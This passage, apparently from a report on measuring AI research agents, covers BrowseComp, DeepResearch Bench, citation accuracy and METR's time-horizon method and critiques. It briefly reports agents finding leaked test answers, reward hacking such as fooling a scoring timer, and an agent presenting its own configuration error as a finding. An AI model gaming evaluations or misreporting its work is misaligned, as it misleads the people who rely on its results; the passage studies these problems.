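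The same model writes the summaries, but Pang and colleagues leave them out of the training objective. A good summary therefore earns no direct credit, even though all the later searches depend on it. Every piece also shares the reward for the final answer, so it is still hard to work out which searches helped.

### BrowseComp and short answers

The survey *Deep Research* (2025) divides tests of these systems into search-oriented and research-oriented ones. The best-known search-oriented test is BrowseComp (2025). According to Allabadi and colleagues, people wrote its 1,266 questions by choosing a person, place or thing and then listing properties that together identify it. One question asks for a short-lived television series from the 1990s whose cast included an actor born in Tennessee, an immigrant from the Caribbean, and someone whose father had worked in law enforcement for over thirty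 years.

A solver might have to go through dozens of series, but a proposed one is quick to check. The question writers made sure that another person couldn't find the answer within ten minutes, and that ChatGPT and an early version of OpenAI's deep research failed to find it.

When BrowseComp came out, most systems scored below 10%, and the best reached about 50% with a lot of computation. OpenAI now lists 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra, 90.8% for Claude Opus 5 and 90.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. With 1,266 questions, scores in this range have a margin of error of roughly 1.5 points either way, so the order of the three means little. Glasseek's 9-billion-parameter model scored 61.6%, higher than the best system of early 2025.

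BrowseComp's question writers work backwards from an answer, so they know that it fits but can't easily rule out that another series fits too. Pang and colleagues therefore have an agent search for rival answers. A more important weakness is that the score depends on a single short answer, while someone who asks whether reminders are worth sending has no known answer to check the report against.

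### DeepResearch Bench and report grading

Du, Xu and colleagues (2025) built *DeepResearch Bench* to grade whole reports. They started with 96,147 queries people had sent to a chatbot with web search, and used the 44,019 that called for deep research to set the number of tasks in each of 22 subjects. Experts then wrote 100 tasks, half in Chinese and half in English.

A language model grades each report against a reference report on the same task. It first decides how much weight the task should give to comprehensiveness, depth, following instructions and readability, and writes specific criteria under each. It then scores both reports on every criterion. If the weighted totals are S for the report and S_ref for the reference, the final score is

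S / (S + S_ref)

expressed as a percentage, so 50 means as good as the reference. OpenAI's 47.0 means that its reports earned roughly 89% as many points as the references did.

A separate procedure checks citations. A model extracts each statement and the web address it cites, removes duplicates, and judges whether the page supports the statement. The table gives results from 2025.

| System | Report score | Citations that support the statement (%) | Supported citations per task |
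|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 48.9 | 81.4 | 111.2 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 47.0 | 78.0 | 40.8 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 42.3 | 90.2 | 31.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 40.7 | 93.7 | 32.5 |
| Grok Deeper Search | 40.2 | 83.6 | 8.2 |

The two systems with the best report scores had the least accurate citations. This is possible because the report grader works from a copy without the citations and never opens the sources, so a well-organised report could still score well with a false claim in every section.

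Du and colleagues compared the grader with human experts on 50 of the Chinese tasks. Given two reports on the same task, the grader and the experts agreed about which was better 71.3% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 68.4% of the time. The grader is therefore about as good a judge as another expert, but neither is very reliable on a single pair, since tossing a coin would give 50%. Averages over many tasks are steadier, and the grader's average scores correlated with the experts' at above 0.99, although this covered only four systems.

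The results may also be biased towards Gemini, which came first, because Gemini's deep research product wrote the reference reports and a Gemini model did the grading. The close match with human averages makes this less of a worry, but references from another source would be better.

*Deep Research of Deep Research* (2026) lists DeepResearch Bench II, LiveResearchBench and DR-Arena among the newer tests. *CompareDR* (2026) improves on the yes-or-no citation check. Its grader decides whether the cited source fully supports a claim, partly supports it, contradicts it or provides too little material, and puts claims without a citation in a separate category. It then judges separately whether the claim holds up on all the available evidence, so that readers can tell a bad citation from a false claim. For example, if a report gives the right figure for missed appointments but links to the wrong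 page, the citation fails and the claim passes.

### Where reports go wrong

In the 2025 results above, about 10% to 22% of the dedicated products' citations didn't support the statement they were attached to. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested three models on unsolved biomedical questions and counted partial support separately. Of 4,649 citations to real papers, 37.4% supported the claim, 46.7% partly supported it and 15.9% pointed to the wrong paper. The last figure fell to 10.6% with a second grading model, so the exact rate depends on the grader. Two of the three models rarely cited invented papers, and most citation problems came from real papers that didn't fully support what the model had written.

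Human reviewers found something similar in *DealsFlow* (2026), which examined reports on possible venture capital investments. They rated 84.2% of 240 cited claims as fully supported, but the reports averaged 12 cited claims each, and 14 of the 20 reports needed at least one correction. The most common correction was to tone down a claim that went further than its source.

Readers can't detect this by checking that the links work. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested 14 models and found that their links generally worked and led to relevant pages, but factual accuracy was the weakest point for every provider. Factual accuracy also fell as models searched more, so extra searching doesn't necessarily make a report more reliable.

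When several agents share the work, an error can enter at different stages. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traces errors by comparing each sentence in a report with the planner's material and the sub-agents' notes. If a note contains the error, the writing agent passed it on. The writing agent can also introduce new errors, such as wrong citations, because each note numbers its sources separately and source 3 in one note may be a different page from source 3 in another.

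Revision causes further losses, so even a request for a tidier layout may make a report less trustworthy. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), OpenAI's system lost an average of 7.0 supported claims and 11.2 citations when it revised a report. After Perplexity's Sonar system reviewed its own drafts, 68% of the new versions had no citations.

Missing sources are harder to measure because a citation check covers only what the report contains. The *DealsFlow* reviewers found nine important issues that the 20 reports had left out. Reviewers who knew the subject less well might not have noticed them.

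The systems also weigh sources poorly. Anthropic's human testers noticed that early agents chose content farms (sites that produce pages mainly to rank highly in searches) over more authoritative sources such as academic papers and personal blogs. Anthropic's automatic tests had missed this problem. Adding advice about source quality to the agents' instructions helped. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its product might struggle to tell authoritative information from rumours and often failed to convey uncertainty.

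*Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) measures a subtler version of this fault, in which a model overstates how closely an earlier paper matches a new research question. The researchers gave six systems the papers, so poor searching couldn't be the cause. Independent checks rejected 26 of the 38 claims (68%) that a paper was a near match. When the systems checked these claims themselves, they rejected 21 of the 26 wrong ones and kept 9 of the 12 correct ones. The systems could often recognise an overstated match when asked to check for it, but they had not applied that judgement when writing their answers.

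The same study found some evidence of false confidence. One system, Astra, treated 8% of a set of questions as open when it searched for papers itself, but 30% when the researchers gave it the papers it had found. Since the papers were the same, at least one of these rates must misrepresent the state of the evidence. Caveats also didn't prevent overstatement. On some of the harder questions, between 58% and 90% of each system's wrong near-match claims came with an acknowledgement that the question was open.

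### Leaked answers and a changing web

An agent that can search the whole web may find the answers to the test it is taking. In 2025, OpenAI found that answers to GAIA, an older set of questions for AI assistants, had leaked widely, so it blocked several sites before testing its product. Pang and colleagues call this problem external leakage, to distinguish it from internal leakage, where a model memorised the answers in training.

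Their software blocks sites known to host test questions, as well as searches and web addresses that contain a test's name. To detect cheating in completed runs, they search each run's record for such addresses and have a model check whether the page really matches the question. In some runs the agent had found earlier agents' solutions. Neither the blocking nor the checking helps with internal leakage, because an agent can recall a memorised answer without visiting a suspicious page.

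Anthropic lowered Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp scores by about a quarter of a percentage point after detecting more cases of leaked answers. The small correction suggests that the leaks Anthropic could recognise account for little of the score.

Running these tests can also change the web. *Emergent stigmergic coordination in AI agents* points out that some commercial sites automatically turn search queries into permanent pages. An agent working on a BrowseComp question may therefore leave traces of its search that later agents can find, much as ants leave scent trails for one another.

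Even without leaks, two runs of the same test may retrieve different pages. Allabadi and colleagues got different rankings when they repeated the same query, so they submitted each query several times and kept the pages that came up most often. The choice of search engine can matter too. OpenRouter, a company that sells access to models, tested several search set-ups and got its best BrowseComp result, 89.0%, from Claude Opus 5 with Perplexity's search. A published score therefore applies to a model with a particular search tool at a particular time. Pages also disappear, and a grader that can't open a page can't check whether it supported the claim. *CompareDR* at least prevents its grader from counting a failed download as a contradiction.

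### Long task or many short searches

METR's definition of a long task excludes searches that people could divide among themselves. Finding the board members of many companies, for example, takes a separate search for each company, and no search depends on the results of another. Sub-agents are most useful for this kind of work, and Anthropic notes that most coding tasks have fewer parts that agents can do in parallel.

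Other questions have more depth. In Glasseek's questions, an agent can follow separate clues in parallel, but it has to identify the French city before it can search for what happened there. Depth depends on the longest chain of clues that must be solved in order, however many pages the agent reads. Pang and colleagues label a question hard if the solver fails or needs many turns, but a solver can also spend many turns on searches it could have run together. The turn-limit test from *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?*, which measures the fewest turns in which an agent can succeed, could distinguish those questions from deep ones.

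OpenAI found that its system's success on expert tasks correlated more strongly with the tasks' estimated economic value than with the hours a person would need to do them. One plausible reason is that human researchers spend much of their time reading, which a system can do quickly and in parallel. If so, the "many hours" of work that OpenAI advertised are a poor guide to how many dependent steps the system can complete.

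Much of a deep research run therefore looks like a series of short retrievals. The reminder question becomes a long task only when one finding determines what to look for next. Nobody could have known at the start to send a sub-agent to check the clinic's charges, because the question arose only when the clinic's figure differed from the trial's. BrowseComp includes some steps like this, but its answers are easy to confirm once found, so it hardly tests whether a system can weigh conflicting sources. A score above 90% is good evidence that a system searches persistently and in the right places, but much weaker evidence that it would have checked the charges.

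## Measuring the length of tasks that models can finish

METR's time horizon is an attempt to measure how long a task an AI system can finish, based on the time the task takes human experts. A BrowseComp score doesn't indicate this, even if it is above 90%. METR's chart of models' horizons against their release dates climbs so steeply that *The New York Times* compared it to Moore's law. According to Nguyen and Fithian, the chart also helped build support for slowing AI development. Each point on it depends on human timings, agent runs and a fitted curve, and critics have found weaknesses in all three.

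### Timing people and running agents

The tasks in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* come from two collections, HCAST and RE-Bench, and a set of shorter software tasks that METR added. The shortest tasks may only require looking up a fact. One of the eight-hour tasks is to speed up a Python program by using a graphics processor.

METR hires people with about five years of relevant experience on average, gives them generally the same instructions and tools as the agents, and asks them to work as fast as they can. A typical task gets about four human attempts. Its length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no valid human time for 29% of the tasks, for instance because too few people succeeded. METR used an expert's estimate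 for these.

The procedure's time estimates are biased in both directions. The people METR hires are new to the project, so they probably take longer than someone who does equivalent work every day. But leaving out failed attempts makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, because the people who failed might have needed much more time.

Before testing a model, METR tries it on a small separate set of tasks to choose a scaffold and fix faults unrelated to the model's ability. METR then runs the agent six times on each task, up to a limit on time and tokens. (Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* gives about eight runs per task.) METR searches the results for reward hacks, and several people review the suspicious runs and decide whether to change their scores.

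The scaffold affects the result. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that when METR replaced its own testing software, Vivaria, with a program called Inspect, o3's estimated horizon on the same tasks fell from 94 to 78 minutes and GPT-4o's from 9.2 to 6.0. Both models had significantly higher success rates under Vivaria, and METR thinks Vivaria's scaffold helped them perform slightly better. Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimate rose from 122 to 164 minutes, but its success rates did not differ significantly between the two programs.

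### From success rates to a horizon

METR summarises each model's runs with a logistic curve. If t is a task's human time in minutes and p is the probability that the model succeeds, the curve is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

The left side is the log-odds of success, which is zero when success and failure are equally likely. On a one-minute task, log₂(t) is zero, so α is the log-odds of success at that length. Each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds by β. Fitting chooses the α and β that make the model's recorded successes and failures most probable.

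Some tasks are variations on one another. To keep a large family of similar tasks from dominating the fit, METR gives a family of n tasks a total weight proportional to √n, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

To find the 50% horizon, set the log-odds to zero. Then β log₂(t) = α, which gives

t₅₀ = 2^(α/β)

At 80% success, the odds are four to one, and ln 4 is about 1.386. Setting the log-odds to this value gives

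t₈₀ = 2^((α − 1.386)/β) = t₅₀ × 2^(−1.386/β)

The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon therefore depends only on β. If β is 0.6, the ratio is 2^(−2.31), or about 0.20. If α is also 3.6, the 50% horizon is 2⁶, or 64 minutes, and the 80% horizon is about 13 minutes.

| Human time | Log-odds of success | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 2.4 | 92% |
| 13 minutes | 1.4 | 80% |
| 64 minutes | 0 | 50% |
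| 256 minutes (about 4 hours) | −1.2 | 23% |
| 1,024 minutes (about 17 hours) | −2.4 | 8% |

This hypothetical model fails one in twelve tasks that would take a person four minutes, and completes one in twelve that would take a person 17 hours. It can therefore sometimes complete tasks longer than its 50% horizon.

The formula is another form of the log-logistic curve from the discussion of half-lives. Its β is ln 2 (about 0.69) times the β used there, because this form expresses length in doublings. A ratio of one eighth between the horizons, roughly what METR found for the best public models in May 2026, gives β = 0.46 here.

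The curve has only two parameters, so it can't fit short and long tasks separately. Getting better at tasks near the 20% horizon can therefore lower the 80% horizon, according to METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026). Suppose the imaginary model improves on long tasks until its 50% horizon is 256 minutes, but this flattens the curve to a β of 0.3. Its 80% horizon would fall from 13 minutes to about 10, even if it got no worse at any short task. METR calls the 80% figure something of an afterthought, and it is best treated as a rough guide to reliability.

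### From under an hour to a working week

METR published its first results in March 2025. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) reported that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or slightly more than tripled each year. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then among the best models, had a horizon of around 50 minutes. They attributed the growth to better logical reasoning, better tool use, and greater reliability and self-awareness in carrying out tasks.

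In January 2026, METR released a revised set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, bringing the total from 170 to 228. The removals and changes mostly dealt with confusing instructions, scoring errors and tasks that were easy to reward-hack. METR then re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The table gives some of the results in minutes, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

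| Model | Old tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version tested) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| GPT-4 (later version) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days on the old tasks to 131 days, or about four months, on the revised ones. Press reports often give the four-month figure for the original chart. For models released since 2024, the doubling time was 89 days. Since 2019, it was still about 196 days, partly because METR reused its old estimates for the three earliest models.

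The drop from 165 to 131 days came mainly from the change of tasks, which lowered the estimates for older models and raised them for newer ones. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a somewhat different mix of difficulty. The sets of models also differed slightly. The drop therefore doesn't mean that AI progress sped up in January. Growth since 2023 was faster than the long-run average on the old tasks too, so there is evidence of a speed-up, but its estimated size depends on which tasks METR uses.

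The newest models soon reached the limit of the revised tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported an estimated horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks.

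On November 20, 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published an update that added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The figures in press coverage come from The Information, as cited in Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026). By these figures, the latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, have a time horizon of about a working week, and the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold each year.

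The figure of "a working week" rests largely on experts' estimates of how long the new tasks would take people, and few people have been timed doing them. Still, the figure is high even by the standards of people who expected fast progress. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of about 40. A 40-hour week would match the 80th percentile more than a month before the end of the year, although the forecast was about the older tasks.

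### Too few long tasks

The uncertainty in METR's estimates comes mostly from its limited number of tasks. In March 2026 it had about 230, ranging in length from one second to more than 20 hours. Tasks differ in more than length, so the kinds that are common at a given length can strongly affect the result. METR said that its confidence intervals were often a factor of two in each direction for this reason. No task was longer than 30 hours, so a horizon of a working week would have been outside the range.

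Data on the longest tasks was especially sparse. Time Horizon 1.1 had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people successfully on only five of them. Cotra counted 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of these at least some of the time, including four reliably, which left few tasks that could distinguish it from a stronger model.

Misjudged runs change the estimated horizon more when the curve is shallow. Suppose that METR observed a 50% success rate near a model's horizon, but the true rate is 40%, and that the whole curve shifts by the same log-odds. The horizon would be shorter by a factor of 1.6 with a β of 0.6, and by a factor of 1.8 with a shallower curve whose β is 0.46. A few misjudged runs on long tasks could cause an error of that size.

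Reward hacking can cause a run to be scored incorrectly. If an agent asked to speed up a program fools the timer instead, the scoring program may record a success on an eight-hour task that the agent never did. METR's checks are meant to catch this, and reviewers can change the score afterwards. A false success on a five-minute task hardly matters among dozens of similar tasks, but one on the longest tasks could change the estimate noticeably. The first figure for a new model is therefore less reliable than one METR has had time to review. METR says the whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

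After the first few attempts at a task, further attempts add little information, so running the agents more often would be a poor substitute for adding more tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found that all of a model's runs on a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with the 60% or so expected if the runs were independent and METR's curve gave the right probabilities.

Adding long tasks makes the estimates more precise. When METR increased the number of these tasks from 14 to 31, the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

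### Equal steps on the chart

METR's chart uses a logarithmic scale, so a rise from 3 to 30 minutes looks as large as a rise from 30 minutes to five hours. This would be a fair picture of progress if a tenfold increase in length always made tasks harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested that assumption on METR's 228 tasks with results from 26 models. They replaced the straight-line term in METR's formula with a flexible curve, f:

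ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂ t)

The same f and β apply to every model, but each model has its own α. The curve can be steep where longer tasks are much harder and nearly flat elsewhere. In a fuller version, each task also has its own difficulty, which Nguyen and Fithian estimate from how all the models did on it. They fitted both versions to some families of tasks and tested them on others. Both versions predicted success better than METR-style curves on all 12 measures.

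Task difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so a model can go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute horizon with only a small improvement in ability. The next tenfold increase requires much more. Horizon estimates in this range should also be unstable, because a small change in success rate produces a large change in the estimate. The estimates for the two GPT-4 versions, both in this range, fell by 35% and 57% when METR changed its tasks.

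The correction mostly affects older models. It made a large difference for six models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, moving some of their estimates outside METR's original confidence intervals. For the strongest models, the competing curves nearly coincide. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. METR doesn't use release dates to estimate horizons, so its method doesn't presuppose the trend.

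Another of their results supports METR's chart. When they plotted each model's α without converting it into minutes, and rescaled the values, the chart looked almost identical to METR's (R² = 0.996). METR's numbers may therefore be a good measure of general ability at these tasks even where the conversion into human time is inaccurate.

Nguyen and Fithian warn that difficulty could again level off, or rise steeply, among tasks longer than those in Time Horizon 1.1. If week-long tasks were barely harder than day-long ones, a model's time horizon could grow from a day to a week without the model getting much better. This is a reason to be careful with the latest figures, especially when the human times are mostly estimates.

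### How well the trend holds up

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 29, 2026) examines how much errors in the human completion times affect METR's results. METR's analysis treats each task's time as exactly known, even if it comes from a few attempts or an expert's guess. ErnestScribbler instead carried the uncertainty in these times through to the final results.

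The models' confidence intervals became 14% wider. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, as expected if leaving them out makes hard tasks look too short. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon could then be anywhere from 2.3 to 12.3 hours, instead of 5.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

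The doubling time is steadier because it depends on ratios. If every human time should be 2.3 times as long, so should every model's horizon. On a logarithmic chart, the whole line moves up but its slope stays the same. At a doubling time of 131 days, the shift equals about five months of progress.

An error that grows with the length of the task is more serious. Suppose that experts estimate one-hour tasks correctly but think that four-hour tasks take eight hours. A model family that seems to double three times in a year, from one hour to eight, has really doubled twice, from one hour to four, so its doubling time is six months instead of four. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which would make long tasks look too short and progress too slow. Overestimates by experts, who supplied the times for most of the long tasks, would have the opposite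 effect.

METR anticipated some of these objections. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the post announcing its first results, it pointed out that even a tenfold error in the horizons would change the date when models reach a given task length by only around two years. A tenfold increase takes 3.3 doublings, or about 23 months at the rate METR had found. At the latest doubling time of 3.6 months, it would take about a year.

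METR also looked for the trend in other data. On SWE-bench Verified, a separate collection of real software tasks, horizons also grew exponentially but doubled in under three months, less than half the seven months METR found on its own tasks. Horizons in several other fields showed similar exponential trends, though at quite different levels. These checks are good evidence that the growth isn't peculiar to METR's tasks, but weaker evidence for any particular speed.

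Other critics have questioned the logistic curve. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* (2025) replied that many curves fit the success rates reasonably well and still produce an exponential trend. This is consistent with the small changes in ErnestScribbler's doubling times. The choice of curve matters more at high success rates, as the dispute over 80% horizons showed.

Extending the trend into the future is riskier than describing the past. Moss fitted four models of progress to the Time Horizon 1.1 data. They matched it about equally well, but their predictions beyond it diverged sharply. METR says that an exponential fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola (a curve that rises towards infinity at a certain date). METR doesn't fit a curve that levels off, because it has seen no sign of a slowdown and small differences in the data would produce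 very different estimates of the ceiling. That is a sensible reason not to estimate a ceiling, but there could still be one.

### What a time horizon does not mean

A 40-hour horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent runs, and it doesn't guarantee that the agent can do such work unsupervised. Someone who gives an agent ten tasks at its 50% horizon should expect about five failures and has to identify which tasks failed.

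METR could in principle publish a 99% horizon, which would be more useful to anyone who can't check the results. But measuring one accurately would require many more tasks, most of them very short. A few broken tasks could also ruin the estimate, because when only one run in a hundred may fail, a single faulty scoring program can make a reliable model seem unreliable.

A model's time horizon also doesn't show that it can do a job, partly because METR measures how long tasks take newcomers. If a freelancer would need two hours to repair the booking program but the business's programmer who maintains it would need 15 minutes, an agent that completes this two-hour task saves the business only 15 minutes of its programmer's time.

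METR's tasks also cover only a few technical fields, and METR expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. In some fields, the time a task takes people may not be a suitable measure of its difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian report that when METR tried the method on video understanding, the time people needed was only weakly related to whether models succeeded.

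The tasks are also more structured than most work, and Kwa and colleagues found that models performed much worse on the less structured ones. In Transformer's *Against the METR graph* (2026), Nathan Witkin argues that the tasks are unrealistic enough that even the 80% figures are easy to misread. METR accepts that its tasks differ from ordinary work in these ways, so the disagreement is mainly about how much people can infer from the chart about the economy.

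The November update partly addresses this by including tasks that require judgement. Models did worse on these than on verifiable tasks, and the gap may be larger in everyday use. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that estimates based on METR's chart far exceed the horizons that OpenAI and Google have measured on their own employees' work.

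## How agents do on real work

OpenAI and Google have both measured how well agents do on tasks that their own employees set at work. These measurements are a useful check on METR's chart because the tasks weren't chosen for being automatically scorable. But employees ask for different things as models improve, so a trend in these measurements is harder to interpret than one on a fixed set of tasks.

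### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

*The jagged frontier*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, gives the most detailed figures. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents succeeded without human intervention 46% of the time in October, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

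In its September report on the same subject, OpenAI explained that it had until then judged success with an "agentic classifier", an AI agent that reviews work sessions and sorts them by outcome. The classifier covered only tasks whose true outcome it could find, and the published rates leave out cases where it was uncertain. OpenAI also estimated how long each task would have taken a person.

These exclusions probably remove a lot of work that requires judgement, because it is much easier to check whether a program ran than whether a research plan was good. If the November figures use the same method, they may overstate how well agents do on research as a whole. The classifier could also be too generous, as Anthropic's engineer found one agent to be when it judged another's work.

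The September report also counted successes with human help. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention, so agents with occasional help completed more than twice as many of these tasks as agents did alone. An intervention could be a serious rescue or a one-line answer to a question, which imply very different things about how much an agent can do.

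Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that OpenAI estimated success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. This gap is wider than the one between March and October.

Such differences make the trend hard to interpret. If researchers delegated only these two kinds of work, and a quarter of the tasks were monitoring, agents would succeed 38.5% of the time. If monitoring grew to half of the tasks, the rate would rise to 52%, even though the agents hadn't improved at either kind.

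OpenAI's researchers changed what they delegated. For its September report, the company sorted the agents' output using Epoch AI's list of research activities, which runs from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. In January, most of the output was research and infrastructure code. By August every category had grown, with notable increases in monitoring and technical help. The Rundown AI notes that better choices about what to delegate could explain part of the rise in success. But people also tend to try harder tasks once they trust a tool, which would hide some of the improvement. Delegation probably doesn't explain the whole rise, since models also improved a great deal on METR's fixed tasks over the same period.

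### What a 46% success rate is worth

An agent that fails more than half the time can still be useful if its failures waste little time. Suppose a researcher spends 30 minutes describing a three-hour task and checking the result, and a failed attempt leaves the whole task still to be done. At a 46% success rate, delegating the task saves 53 minutes on average. If describing and checking take 90 minutes, delegating adds 7 minutes on average.

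OpenAI's researchers evidently find delegation worthwhile. In October, their median daily use of agents was worth $2,400 at the prices OpenAI charges developers, four times the August figure. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users reached $23,000 a day. OpenAI also surveyed 101 people, and the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. Nobody had to make this trade, and the researchers don't pay developer prices for their tokens, so the usage and survey figures may both exaggerate the agents' value.

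In interviews, the researchers were more critical. They complained about the agents' research judgement and about "AI slop", meaning careless machine-made work. They said that people had come up with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for the pre-training of GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas. The researchers work for the company that makes the product, so they may be biased in its favour, but this makes their complaints more persuasive.

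### The share of research that Claude leads

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic counts a task as led by Claude if Claude completes most of it from a broad prompt, under human supervision. In one example, Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the repair.

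Anthropic's 26% is the share of its staff's work that Claude could lead, weighted by how long each task would take a person, so a task that takes a working day counts eight times as much as one that takes an hour. OpenAI's 46% is a success rate. Claude could lead 26% of the work with no failures if staff gave it only the tasks it was sure to complete, or while failing at most of what it tried if they gave it everything. Comparing the two figures therefore doesn't show which company has the better agents.

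Anthropic's estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings, and models tend to overrate their own work. This makes the size of Claude's share more doubtful than its growth. If the true share in August was half the estimate, it still grew more than thirteenfold since February, assuming the February estimate was accurate. But a change in how Claude rates tasks could also distort the trend. An engineer who checks each repair before it goes live is also still doing part of the job.

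### Epoch AI tries to automate itself

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, has tested agents on its own work. In February 2026 Anson Ho, a senior researcher there, tried to hand a set of tasks from the job to AI, and it failed all of them. Ho expected this to change by the end of the decade.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe a larger trial in October. They gave six models regular tasks from five categories, including graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results as they would grade an employee's. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra came first, meeting 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would automate a task only if a model met all of them.

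A score of 65% may overstate how much of the work the agents did, because the requirements they met may have been the easier ones. They could suggest promising research directions, for example, but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run. Hong and colleagues would have rejected or revised every output if a person had submitted it.

One failure shows why a person still had to read the results carefully. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Somebody who read only the write-up would have found each step reasonable. The agent had evidence of its mistake but misread it, much as the multi-agent systems failed to act on evidence in their own failed runs.

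In another task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphics to learn from but still produced a chart with too much information. Epoch's designer made a simple chart for the same task. In general, the models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgement or picking up a pattern from examples.

In November, Epoch reported results for six models, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that these two led the Epoch Capabilities Index, but that none of the six met the standard for employees.

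Epoch's choice of tasks makes the result look somewhat worse for the models. Before the October trial, Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If tasks leave the set once a model can do them, the remaining tasks will always be ones that models fail. The standard is also strict, since a good employee's first draft might miss a requirement or two, and the employee would normally get comments and a second chance. Still, small omissions alone can't explain an average as low as 65%.

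A reader of the October post compared it with the Remote Labor Index, a test of 240 real freelance projects. The best agent had automated only 2.5% of the work, and GPT-5 had automated 1.7%. Nearly half of the failures were below professional standard, and more than a third were incomplete or badly formed. GPT-5 is more than a year old, so these rates are out of date, but agents in Epoch's trial also produced work that was only nearly right.

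### METR's judgement tasks

In one of the judgement tasks in METR's November 2026 update, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Designing such tests is part of METR's own job, and the designs are difficult to check automatically because a test can run without errors and still measure nothing of interest.

Newsroom America, which summarises coverage by *MIT Technology Review*, reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful, but also that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both could be true if the bar is for competent work, since a competent test may still not be worth running. The findings suggest that the models made real progress over the year, but that METR probably would not yet let AI take over designing its tests.

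In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The task has no answer key, so the result depends on whose ratings count as good. A model could lose points by reasoning badly or by having different standards from the human raters.

Matt Putz, a researcher who worked on the update with Kinniment and colleagues, expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish. Expert graders are slow and expensive, and their standards may change as they see better work. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and frequent critic of AI benchmarks, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

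### Naam's comparison

OpenAI acknowledges that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on the tasks in METR's original collection. The disagreement is over how large the gap is and what it means.

Naam compares time horizons at 80% success. Few models have both a horizon that METR measured directly and a matching record of office work, so Naam converts the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR horizons. The converted horizons are 33 times as long as those OpenAI found for the same models on its employees' work. For Google's figures, published in the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, the ratio is 41. Using *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast of very fast progress, instead of the index gives ratios of 111 for OpenAI and 114 for Google.

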